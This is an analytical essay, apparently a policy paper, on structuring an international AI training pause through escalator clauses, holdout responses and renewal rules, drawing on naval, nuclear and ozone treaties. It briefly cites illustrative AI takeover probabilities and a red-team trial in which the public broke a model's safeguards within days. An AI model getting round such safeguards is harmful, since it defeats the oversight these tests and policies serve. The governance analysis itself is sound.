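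If Britain had claimed another 15,000 tons of destroyers because of a French building programme, it would have raised its 150,000-ton limit by 10%. The United States could then have added 15,000 tons too, and Japan 10,550. Japan could therefore have built more destroyers for the Pacific because of French destroyers in the Mediterranean, even though France was not the main concern in the Pacific. The same would happen in an AI pause if a holdout that worried only China led to a higher cap for American laboratories.

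Proportionate increases kept the balance between the parties, so Britain could not use a French shipbuilding programme to gain on the United States. But Article 21 let the government that wanted more ships decide whether there was a threat and how large the response should be.

### A gun limit that depended on Japan

Japan had given notice by the time the next treaty was ready in March 1936, and neither Japan nor Italy would sign it. The United States, France and Britain signed, along with several British dominions and India. *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (Davis, 1936) lists the two absences and the failure to reduce total tonnage as the treaty's "regrettable but unavoidable omissions". The treaty mainly limited individual ships and required the parties to exchange building plans.

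One of those limits, the reduction of the maximum gun on a capital ship from 16 inches to 14, was provisional. Under Article 4, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the limit would go back to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the reduction by the time the treaty came into force, and in any case by 1 April 1937. Japan declined on 27 March 1937. According to Hansard (1937), a member of the House of Commons suggested that the treaty's value was now "practically nil", and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, disagreed.

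Article 4 had two features that would suit an AI pause. It was automatic, so nobody had to accuse Japan of anything or vote on the consequences. It also restored the old limit when the lower one lapsed, rather than leaving no limit. A pause with a cap of 10^24 operations could similarly revert to 10^25 if a named holdout had not joined within a year.

However, the clause let Japan raise everyone's limit by doing nothing. The prospect of a lapse puts pressure on a holdout only if it wants the pause to continue. A state that is using the pause to catch up has a reason to join if its refusal would let American and Chinese laboratories resume work, but one that would prefer the pause to fail, perhaps because it profits from selling chips, would let the deadline pass.

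States that comply early can also lose out. As Navy General Board explains, Britain armed the first two battleships of the *King George V* class with 14-inch guns because it expected the lower limit to apply, and it was left with those guns after the limit rose. Parties to a provisional AI pause should put off any step they can't easily reverse, such as dismantling chips, until the holdout has joined or the deadline has passed.

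### The escalation of 1938

If an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship over the treaty's limits, such as the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, Article 25 let each party depart from those limits as far as it considered necessary for its security. The limits did not lapse automatically, because a party first had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why. The parties would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible. After 90 days, each party could go ahead unless they had agreed otherwise.

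On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for explicit assurances that it was not building ships above the limits, and said they would otherwise resume their freedom of action. Eden cited "persistent and cumulative reports" as evidence (Hansard, 1938). One member of Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons, while *Time* magazine mentioned 46,000. Japan replied on 12 February, refusing both to give the information and to discuss future limits (Hansard, 1938). It had already begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

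The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the 16-inch gun limit unchanged. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure but this was the lowest the three could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain said it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day. Italy, which had stayed out in 1936, acceded on 2 December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

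The escalator preserved much of the agreement. Without it, the parties would have had to choose between keeping the old limit while Japan ignored it and abandoning limits on battleship size. Instead, they raised the size limit by 29%, kept the gun limit and continued exchanging building plans. The consultation also gave Britain a chance to argue for a smaller increase. Italy may have found the higher limit easier to accept, though it could have had other reasons for joining.

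But it did nothing to restrain Japan. The procedure was intended to keep the parties level with the outsider, but they so underestimated the ship Japan was building that their new limit was at least 15,000 tons below it. The increase was also the largest that any of the three parties insisted on, because a party that wanted a smaller one could not hold the others to it. War began in Europe 14 months later, and Article 24 let a party at war suspend its obligations. The protocol is therefore weak evidence about how long a treaty can survive by raising its limits, but fairly good evidence that governments under pressure can agree on a new limit within a few months.

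### Pressure on the holdout

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took the opposite approach. Article 4 restricted trade with non-parties rather than letting the parties produce more because a non-party did. The parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force in 1989. They later banned exports to non-parties, and the protocol also provided for bans on imported products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could be exempt if a meeting of the parties found that it was observing the limits.

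Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed, because manufacturers also found substitutes and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones with the cost. But the rules did reverse the usual advantage of staying out. A factory in a non-party could make the chemicals without limit but lost most of its foreign customers.

A chip embargo would put similar pressure on a holdout that imports its hardware. Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would offer member states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. An AI pause should also copy the Washington Treaty's rule on shipyards by barring parties from letting outsiders rent their data centres for training runs above the cap. Otherwise a holdout could carry out such a run without any chips of its own.

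Scher and colleagues also suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but might be unable to sign, could follow a pause the way it follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the inspectorate. The ozone exemption was similar, since it depended on a state's conduct rather than its signature.

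This kind of pressure takes time. Finke contrasts ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear, with AI development, which is fast and exponential. The ozone treaty could wait twenty years for the last states to join. An embargo also leaves a holdout with the chips it already has. If the third state in the example has 5,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 19 months. Many holdouts might give in before then, but the parties need to know what they are allowed to do about one that does not.

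### Company policies that depend on rivals

AI companies already have something like escalator clauses in their own safety policies. OpenAI added one in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It would first:

- establish that the risks really have changed;
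- tell the public that it is changing its requirements;
- conclude that the change adds little to the overall danger of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version, which dropped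 the pledge to pause (Anthropic 2026). Semafor quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework were vaguer. They stated that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but included no test for deciding whether others had done so.

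The OpenAI clause is stricter than Article 25 in one respect, because OpenAI promises to stay more careful than the rival whose release prompted the change, while a party to the 1936 treaty could match or exceed the outsider. But the clause is looser in other respects, since OpenAI judges the evidence itself and does not have to consult anyone or wait.

The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released an unsafe system, each further company can argue that its own adjustment adds little to the danger. If five companies each add a tenth to the existing risk and consider that negligible, together they have increased it by half. A pause among companies would therefore need a body that can see all their adjustments and judge them together.

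The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government keep the same flexibility if it slows American companies while China stays out. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government would set a maximum. The United States could lower the maximum if China adopted similar rules and raise it if China accelerated. In the group's illustrative figures, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the rules might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. The group thinks an agreement that included China could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with a year or so if the United States acted alone. This is a good reason to favor bringing a strong holdout into the agreement over escalating against it.

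### A holdout at three times the cap

Suppose in the example agreement, the third state uses a thousand of its chips to train a model with 3 × 10^24 operations. The run takes 87 days and is three times the size the United States and China allow themselves.

Under a full-release clause, a modest project in a third country would free the two largest powers from the pause. A country with a million chips could then complete a run of about 3.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than a thousand times the size of the holdout's. Each power would also have to assume that the other was doing so. The race between them would restart, and it would soon concern them more than the holdout.

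An escalator clause would raise the cap to 3 × 10^24 and keep the inspectors in place. The United States and China could each train a model as large as the holdout's, and each could still check that the other trained nothing larger.

Even if the parties match a holdout's number of operations, they may not match its capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. The transformer design behind modern language models alone cut them by a factor of about seven. If the pause restricts research but the holdout continues it, a run of 3 × 10^24 operations by the holdout two years later would match one of nine times as many operations using the old methods. Parties still using the methods they had at signing would therefore need a cap of 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

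| Response | Largest run allowed to each party | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cap | 10^24 | Continue |
| Match the holdout's operations | 3 × 10^24 | Continue |
| Match its capability after two years of better methods | 2.7 × 10^25 | Continue |
| Full release | No limit; 3.5 × 10^27 in 100 days with a million chips | Likely to end |

The parties could instead stay at 3 × 10^24 and allow themselves to use the methods that the holdout has published. The MIRI draft already provides for a list of approved techniques, and the technical body could add these methods to it. This seems safer than a much higher cap, because it gives the parties nothing that the holdout does not have. It would not work if the holdout kept its methods secret.

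The cap also probably should not rise as soon as a holdout exceeds it. If the parties' best model from before the pause took 10^26 operations and the holdout's took 3 × 10^24, better methods alone, improving by a factor of three a year, would need a little over three years to bring a run of the holdout's size level with the parties' model. The holdout could catch up much sooner by using more chips. Unlike the old ships under a battleship treaty, old models do not wear out, so the parties could leave the cap alone until the holdout came within a factor of ten of their best one. In this example, that would take about 13 months through better methods alone, and the parties could use the time to try an embargo or an offer of membership.

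Raising the cap may also help the holdout. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. A holdout would presumably learn from the parties in the same way, so if the United States and China matched its training run and released the resulting models, they would give it better models to copy. A model trained under an escalator should stay inside secure data centres unless the parties agree to release it.

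Repeated matching would eventually undo the pause. If the holdout trebled the size of its runs each time and the parties followed, the fifth increase would take the cap past 10^26. With a 90-day procedure for each increase, this could happen in 15 months. The 1936 treaty had a better rule for cruisers, limiting them to 8,000 tons but allowing a party that felt threatened to build up to a second limit of 10,000. An AI escalator clause could likewise stop at 10^25 and require a new agreement for any further increase.

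### Who certifies the holdout's advance

In 1938 the parties had no proof of what Japan was building, so they asked, and treated its refusal to answer as sufficient. Asking an AI holdout a similar question would take little effort and might occasionally lead to an invitation to inspect. But a holdout has no duty to reply, and a state may keep its data centres secret for reasons unrelated to large training runs.

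The physical evidence would be poorer than it was for battleships, because a run of this size needs so few chips that satellites are unlikely to reveal them. The best evidence would probably be the model itself, which experts could test against the parties' own models if the holdout released it. They could also estimate the maximum size of the holdout's runs from records of chip sales. A holdout that released nothing would be much harder to assess, and one that wanted attention might exaggerate.

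The technical panel that rules on breaches could make this finding too. It should publish a range and raise the cap only to the bottom of that range. If its estimate ran from 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24, the parties could train at 2 × 10^24 while the panel gathered more evidence. This rule risks repeating the mistake of 1938, when the parties underestimated Japan, but their older models give them some room for error.

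Leaving the decision to the two governments would cause trouble whether they had to agree or could act alone. Under the MIRI draft, both the United States and China must approve a lasting change to the training limits, so either could block an increase, and the other might then withdraw from the whole agreement. Under a clause like Article 21, either could raise its own limit by declaring itself threatened. A government that regretted signing would find this much easier than inventing a breach, because the holdout is not a party to the proceedings and nobody has to prove that it broke a rule. The government's intelligence agency would only need to produce a high estimate, which the other government might be unable to check.

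Mistakes would at least do less damage under an escalator than under full release. With the 2% risk of a false finding per quarter assumed earlier, the panel would make slightly less than one such mistake on average in ten years. If each mistake tripled the cap, the parties would probably end up with a working agreement and a cap of 10^24 or 3 × 10^24. If any mistake led to full release, the pause would have only about a 45% chance of lasting ten years.

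A government could also create the threat itself by letting its companies sell chips to a friendly holdout, or letting its researchers move there, and then cite the result as a reason to raise the cap. The clause should bar a party from invoking an advance that depended on chips, computing or staff it had supplied. Chip records would usually show where the hardware came from, but it would be harder to decide who was responsible for researchers who had left on their own.

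Even with these safeguards, a determined holdout can push the cap up to the second limit. The parties could reduce its reward by making the increase temporary, so that the cap would return to 10^24 a fixed period after the holdout joined or shut down its project. They could also let the holdout join and keep its existing model. Italy accepted the naval limits only after they had risen. Similarly, a holdout that has already trained at 3 × 10^24 would find a cap at that level easier to accept than a lower one.

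## Setting an end date and a way to renew

The example agreement expires after five years. Its drafters could instead have let it continue until the parties decide otherwise. That choice determines whether the government that wants to extend the pause or the one that wants to end it needs the other's agreement in 2031. The drafters also have to choose whether the agreement ends on a date, such as 1 January 2032, or on a condition, such as a finding that developers can control the systems they want to build. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but the danger may not have passed by then. A condition can follow the danger more closely, provided the parties can agree on whether developers have met it.

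### How the default changes the bargaining

Suppose that in 2031 two more years of pause would be worth 10 units to China and 2 to the United States, compared with letting it end. If the pause continues by default, both governments get these gains without conceding anything. If it ends unless both renew, the United States can withhold its signature even though it wants the pause. Negotiators who split the total gain of 12 equally would leave each side with 6, so China would give the United States something worth 4, perhaps trade concessions.

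Now suppose Washington would prefer the pause to end and counts two more years as a loss of 3. With an end date, China has to offer compensation worth at least 3 for a renewal, which it can do. If the pause continues by default, Washington must accept the loss or withdraw. If withdrawing would mean losing 4 in reputation and trade, Washington stays and gets no compensation. If it would mean losing only 2, Washington can credibly threaten to leave, and China has to offer at least 1 to keep it in the pause.

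The party that cares less about the pause is therefore better placed under an end date than under automatic continuation, and the reverse is true for the other party. An easy withdrawal clause makes the two arrangements more alike, though letting an agreement lapse, unlike withdrawing, doesn't require a government to explain itself. The danger of an end date is that a government may delay renewal only to bargain and then run out of time.

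### New START's one extension

New START came close to ending that way in 2021. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Article XIV of the *New START Treaty* kept it in force for ten years, until February 2021, and allowed an extension of "no more than five years". In late 2020 the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Joe Biden then became president and agreed to the full five years. The two countries completed the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The threat to let the treaty lapse had won no concessions, and the treaty survived because the US presidency changed before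 it expired.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications. It said it would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and it wanted France and Britain included in any future arms control talks. The United States stopped its own data exchanges in response. Thomas Wright, a White House official under Biden, later called what remained a "zombie extension". Russia complied with the numerical limits better than with the inspections. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

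The two governments had used all five years at once, so they had nothing left to extend in 2026. President Putin proposed in September 2025 that both keep to the main limits for one more year, informally and without verification. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. "If it expires, it expires," he said in January, according to DW (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reported talks in Abu Dhabi about a six-month informal arrangement, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. Hours after the expiry, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and to address China's growing arsenal, but China declined to join disarmament talks.

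The limits have had no legal force since then. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe them for as long as the United States did, but no inspector can check whether it does. In May the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the United States, Britain and France had decided to enlarge their arsenals, partly because of concern about Russia. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), and they set no timetable (The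 Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Nuclear forces change slowly enough that a ten-month gap is survivable. If both countries loaded every warhead they could, their arsenals might nearly double, but the Federation of American Scientists expects that refitting American submarines would take many months and land-based missiles longer. Only bombers could be ready within days or weeks. In an AI pause, every installed chip could be ready that quickly.

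The parties could take their extensions in instalments, so that using one does not use up the rest. They could also approve the option to renew when they ratify the agreement, so that a later president would not need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. A standstill clause could keep the cap and the inspections in force for, say, 180 days after the end date while talks continue. The clause would only postpone the deadline, but it would have been better than an unanswered offer with no inspections.

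When the agreement ends relative to elections also matters. If the example agreement begins under Trump in January 2027, the president elected in 2028 will decide on renewal during 2031, the year before the next election. This timing seems better than an end date two weeks after an inauguration, when a new government may not have a policy yet.

### How the NPT became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a fixed term. The American and Soviet drafters had proposed an unlimited one, but Italy, West Germany and other countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them for ever while five states kept theirs. As a compromise, Article X called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970 to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The conference could not end the treaty at once, and a decision by a majority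 of the parties would bind them all.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear powers and their allies wanted a permanent treaty. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries proposed successive terms of 25 years, which would have preserved a regular chance to demand progress on disarmament. Canada gathered more than a hundred signatures for indefinite extension, comfortably over half of the parties, so it was clear that indefinite extension would win a vote.

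The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, still wanted to avoid a vote, because making the treaty permanent over the opposition of a large minority would have been a bad start. He built on a South African proposal to assemble a package that combined the extension with stronger five-yearly reviews and a set of principles that included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996. Arab states, led by Egypt, objected that Israel remained outside the treaty, so the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. On 11 May, the conference adopted the package and the resolution without a vote.

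When the states without nuclear weapons agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, they gave up a lasting source of bargaining power in exchange for promises. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons. The disappointed governments could refuse to agree on a final document at later reviews, but this did little harm to the nuclear powers. Permanence was still worth having, because a treaty that needed renewal in 2020 might not have got it, given three failed reviews in a row.

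For a pause among many states, the voting rule is the most useful part of this history. Under a consensus rule, any one of more than 170 governments could have blocked the extension until its demands were met. A majority rule gave opponents a reason to bargain over the terms instead. Such a rule would not help a pause with two parties, and in a larger one the United States and China would probably insist that any majority include them both. Parties asked to accept a permanent pause should also get binding promises in return, for instance by tying access to chips to the extension.

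### The staged limits in the Iran deal

The Iran deal's provisions had different end dates. The right to restore UN sanctions expired in October 2025, but the limits on uranium enrichment were scheduled to last longer. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope needed for fuel or weapons.

| Years into the deal | What was due to lapse |
|---|---|
| About 8 | The ban on making certain advanced centrifuges, in part |
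| 10 | The limit of 5,060 working centrifuges, all of an old type |
| 15 | The limits on purity (3.67%) and stock (300 kilograms), and the ban on enrichment at the Fordow site |
| 20 | Monitoring of centrifuge manufacture |
| 25 | Monitoring of uranium ore production |

Defenders of the schedule argued that there would have been no deal without it. Iran maintained that it had a right to enrich uranium as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would not accept permanent special restrictions. The temporary limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. A later American president would also have the same options as before, with better information from the inspectors.

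Critics, including Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, replied that Iran only had to wait, because the limits would lapse on schedule however it behaved, and it would then have a large and lawful enrichment industry. President Obama conceded part of this in April 2015, when he said that by years 13 to 15 of the deal, the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb might have shrunk almost to zero. Trump cited the expiry dates as one reason for leaving the deal in 2018.

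Nobody can find out who was right, because the United States left the deal before any of the enrichment limits had lapsed. The claim that the schedule secured agreement has better support, since Iran signed and kept to its limits until a year after the American exit. But the dates also helped undo the deal by giving its opponents in Washington an argument that grew stronger each year.

Postponement is worth more in an AI pause than in the Iran deal, because researchers could use a five-year pause to learn how to control stronger systems, while nothing was expected to make enriched uranium less dangerous during the deal's fifteen years. The order in which the deal's terms were due to expire is also worth copying. Monitoring would have continued for five to ten years after the limits ended, so other governments would have seen what Iran did without them. An AI pause could likewise end the cap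 in 2032 and keep inspectors until 2037.

### The last-period problem

A known end date weakens cooperation before it arrives. Take the repeated game used earlier to analyse breaches, in which each side gets 2 per period if both keep to the cap and 1 if both race, while a lone cheat gets 3 and its victim 0. With periods of 100 days, a five-year pause has about 18 of them. The standard argument, called backward induction, starts from the end:

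1. In period 18, cheating pays better whatever the other side does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), and there is no later period in which to suffer for it. Both sides cheat.
2. In period 17, both know that the next period will be a race anyway. Good behaviour now cannot prevent it, so both cheat again.
3. The same reasoning applies to period 16 and every earlier one, so the pause collapses on its first day.

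Governments do not behave quite like this. Russia and the United States stayed at or near New START's limits until the treaty ended, even after inspections had stopped. The argument holds only if both sides are certain when the agreement will end and certain that the other reasons the same way.

A chance of renewal is enough to stop the backward induction. A side that cheats in period 18 gains 1. Suppose it also forfeits a possible two-year extension, during which both sides would keep to the cap. That extension is worth 1 more than a race in each of seven periods, or about 5.5 in total with the discount factor of 0.94 assumed earlier. Complying is then the better choice if the chance of renewal is at least 18%. But if both sides know that the extension will be the last, as with New START's single extension, backward induction starts again inside it.

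Enforcement also weakens near the end of the pause. With the 100-day head start from the earlier example, if a party began a hidden run after 23 September 2031, the others would not respond before the pause expired.

Countries could do much of their preparation for the end of the pause without breaking any rule. Suppose a country starts the pause with a million AI chips and doubles its stock every year. It would have 16 million after four years and 32 million when the pause ends after five, with half of the final stock arriving in the last year. A training run that would have taken 100 days at the start would then take about three, if the country could use all its chips together. A rival that had built up its stock at the same rate but trusted in renewal and stopped buying at the start of 2031, a year before the end, would have only 16 million. Neither government would want to risk falling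 that far behind, so both would keep buying, and their larger stocks would make the restart more dangerous. Two more years of pause at the same rate would bring each country's stock to 128 million.

New START is a small example of lawful preparation for a treaty's end. In July 2025, seven months before the treaty expired, Congress voted $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with it. The work was to begin after 1 March 2026. Russia's suspension of the treaty may explain the vote as well as the approaching expiry does. The treaty's drafters had foreseen the general problem and limited both deployed and non-deployed launchers so that neither side could keep a large reserve.

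Finke thinks a pause might likewise need extra limits on preparation in its final months, which would make the pause harder to enforce. With a fixed date, companies also know when to concentrate their lobbying. A laboratory that could use 32 million idle chips once the pause ended would have a strong interest in the renewal decision.

### Conditions in place of a date

Finke compares seven ways of deciding when to relax the limits and grades each against four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means a government can get out if its own assessment changes, and precedent means the approach has worked in earlier treaties.

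| When the limits relax | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition; all must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
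| When preparedness has improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| When a new body has written the conditions | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks the criteria in order of importance as accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the governments take the danger about as seriously as nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke assigns no weights. If we weight the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order and count the grades as 1, 2 and 3, improved preparedness comes first with 23 points out of 30, and a period without incidents comes second with 21.

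That second-place ranking looks too generous. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so the parties would at least have incidents to count. But somebody who wanted the pause to continue could stage incidents. More seriously, five quiet years with models below the cap provide little evidence about models above it, as Finke acknowledges.

A global AI project would let governments restrain one developer instead of many competing ones. But it would need more cooperation than states have perhaps ever managed, and it could become powerful compared with any single member. If the condition for ending the pause required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the pause in force by staying out.

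Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with stronger AI. The parties might appoint a council of experts to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the pause. The sensible rule would be to keep the pause as long as it substantially reduces that risk (Finke's wording reverses this, presumably by mistake). Governments may not want to delegate such a broad judgment, since some will care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and some will be more cautious than the council.

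Narrower questions would leave the council less discretion. Finke sketches several:

- **Proof.** Developers extract the algorithms a model has learned and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. Many people in the field regard this as intractable for capable models.
- **Attack.** Well-paid testers spend a fixed time trying to make a model produce harmful output. In one trial lasting 3,000 hours in total, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.
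- **Explanation.** Researchers list the concepts a model uses internally and show that these account for its output. They have no agreed standard for when such a list is complete.
- **Planning.** Each government submits a report on how it would handle job losses and international tensions.

In the attack test, a condition that looked satisfied after months of professional testing failed within a week when more people tried to break it. The other conditions could also look satisfied when they are not, and Finke does not regard any of these conditions as sufficient alone.

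### Five years to write the conditions

Since nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the limits, Finke recommends requiring the parties to write one during the pause. The agreement would last five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

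Finke takes the idea from the ozone agreements, in which governments committed first to research and only later to cuts. AI develops too fast for that order, so Finke's limits apply from the first day and the conditions come later. The parties must approve the conditions because an independent body might set them too strictly or too loosely. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of parties could be enough if unanimity looked unlikely.

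The recommendation handles ignorance sensibly, but it relies heavily on goodwill in 2031. A government that wants the pause to end can reject every proposed condition and then decline the extension. The plan also has no stated provision for what happens after the two extra years, so the last-period problem would return in 2033. The organisation should publish its draft conditions by the end of the third year, which would give the parties two years to negotiate and show early whether one of them was stalling. The parties could also make the two-year extension repeatable.

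### Reviews every three years

The MIRI draft has no end date. Under Article XIV, its Executive Council calls a review conference every three years, compared with every five for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and think it may need to be shorter still. All parties can attend and recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them, and either the United States or China can block an amendment in the Council.

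Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, because nobody knows how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. They would rather prepare for a pause of decades and end it early if leaders decide they can. They suggest conditions for lifting the limits: a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

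Some supporters of Plan A complain that this is not an exit plan. They argue that the draft bans much of the research that could make AI safe, because safety researchers learn most from studying capable models and using them as assistants. Slowing this research would delay the end of the pause. They also report that regimes of this kind often broke down in war games, so the pause may not last for decades.

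Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a body that can change the rules, and can approve development once researchers produce convincing safety cases. They argue that anything more specific written today would be guesswork, and that the people in charge later will know more. Safety researchers who needed more computing power for an important experiment could apply for it. The critics answer that a body that approves development in steps has in effect adopted Plan A. They would let development begin sooner, with models that people can control even if they do not fully trust them.

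The defenders are right that the draft contains a way to end the pause, but no rule requires the Council to use it. Under Article XIV, the review conference assesses whether the agreement is achieving its purposes, but not whether the world still needs it. The drafters could move their suggested conditions into the article and require the Council to publish a reasoned decision on them at every review. This would not settle the dispute over research, which depends on how dangerous it would be to study more capable models.

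### When the parties disagree about safety

Suppose in late 2031 American officials believe developers can safely go above the cap and Chinese officials do not. Under Finke's plan, the United States declines to renew and the pause ends on 1 January 2032. China then has to join a race it considers reckless or stay out while the United States goes ahead. Under the MIRI draft, China withholds its consent and the pause continues. The United States can wait for the next review, break the rules, or withdraw under terms that would leave it with almost none of its AI chips.

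Each default guards against a different mistake. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of correctly judging whether AI is safe, independently of the other, and votes accordingly.

| Default | Chance of ending the pause when AI is still unsafe | Chance of continuing it when AI is already safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless both renew | 36% | 4% |
| Continues unless both agree to end it | 4% | 36% |

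If two governments each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging whether a pause is still needed, an end date creates a 36% chance that the pause ends too early, because one mistaken government is enough to block renewal (1 − 0.8²). If the pause continues by default, both have to be mistaken, and the chance falls to 4% (0.2²). The risk with an end date also builds up with each vote. A pause that needed renewal in 2032 and again in 2034 would have only a 41% chance of surviving both votes, even if AI remained unsafe throughout. When a pause continues by default, the parties can still end it at a review if it has gone on too long, and the chance that it wrongly survives two reviews is about 13%. Each review also adds a 4% chance of lifting the cap too early, but this risk grows slowly.

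Anyone who thinks a premature end could be fatal should therefore prefer a pause that continues by default. Someone who thinks the danger is modest, or that a long pause would deny people cures and income, has reason to prefer an end date. The assumptions make both systems look better than they are, because governments do not judge independently or disinterestedly. A country that expects to win the race will more easily believe that AI is safe, while one that is behind may keep discovering dangers for as long as the pause lets it catch up.

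Drafters could also make a limited change the default if the parties disagree. If there is no agreement by 1 January 2032, the cap could rise tenfold to 10^25 operations, with inspections continuing and any further increase requiring the consent of both parties. Washington would get some of the development it wanted, and Beijing could still inspect American data centres. The technical body could test the new models before the next review, which would give both governments evidence that neither had in 2031. However, a cap of 10^25 operations may be too high once methods have improved. The technical body should therefore be able to hold the cap at its old level for a fixed period, perhaps six months, if tests on existing models show a specific danger.

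## Preparing for the restart before the pause begins

The two governments may not agree on any of these defaults, or an unrelated dispute may suddenly end the pause. Each would then resume development as fast as its chips and methods allowed, which could leave the world worse off than if nobody had paused. The nuclear powers did something similar between 1958 and 1962, when they stopped testing weapons for almost three years and then tested more than ever before.

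### The nuclear test moratorium

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. Talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva that day. Britain made a similar offer. The United States and the Soviet Union hurried to finish their experiments before the pause. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before, and the Soviet Union 34, up from 16. The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, three days after the talks opened, and then all three countries stopped.

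No treaty bound the governments. Each had only announced what it would do, and none admitted inspectors. When Eisenhower's commitment ran out at the end of 1959, he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

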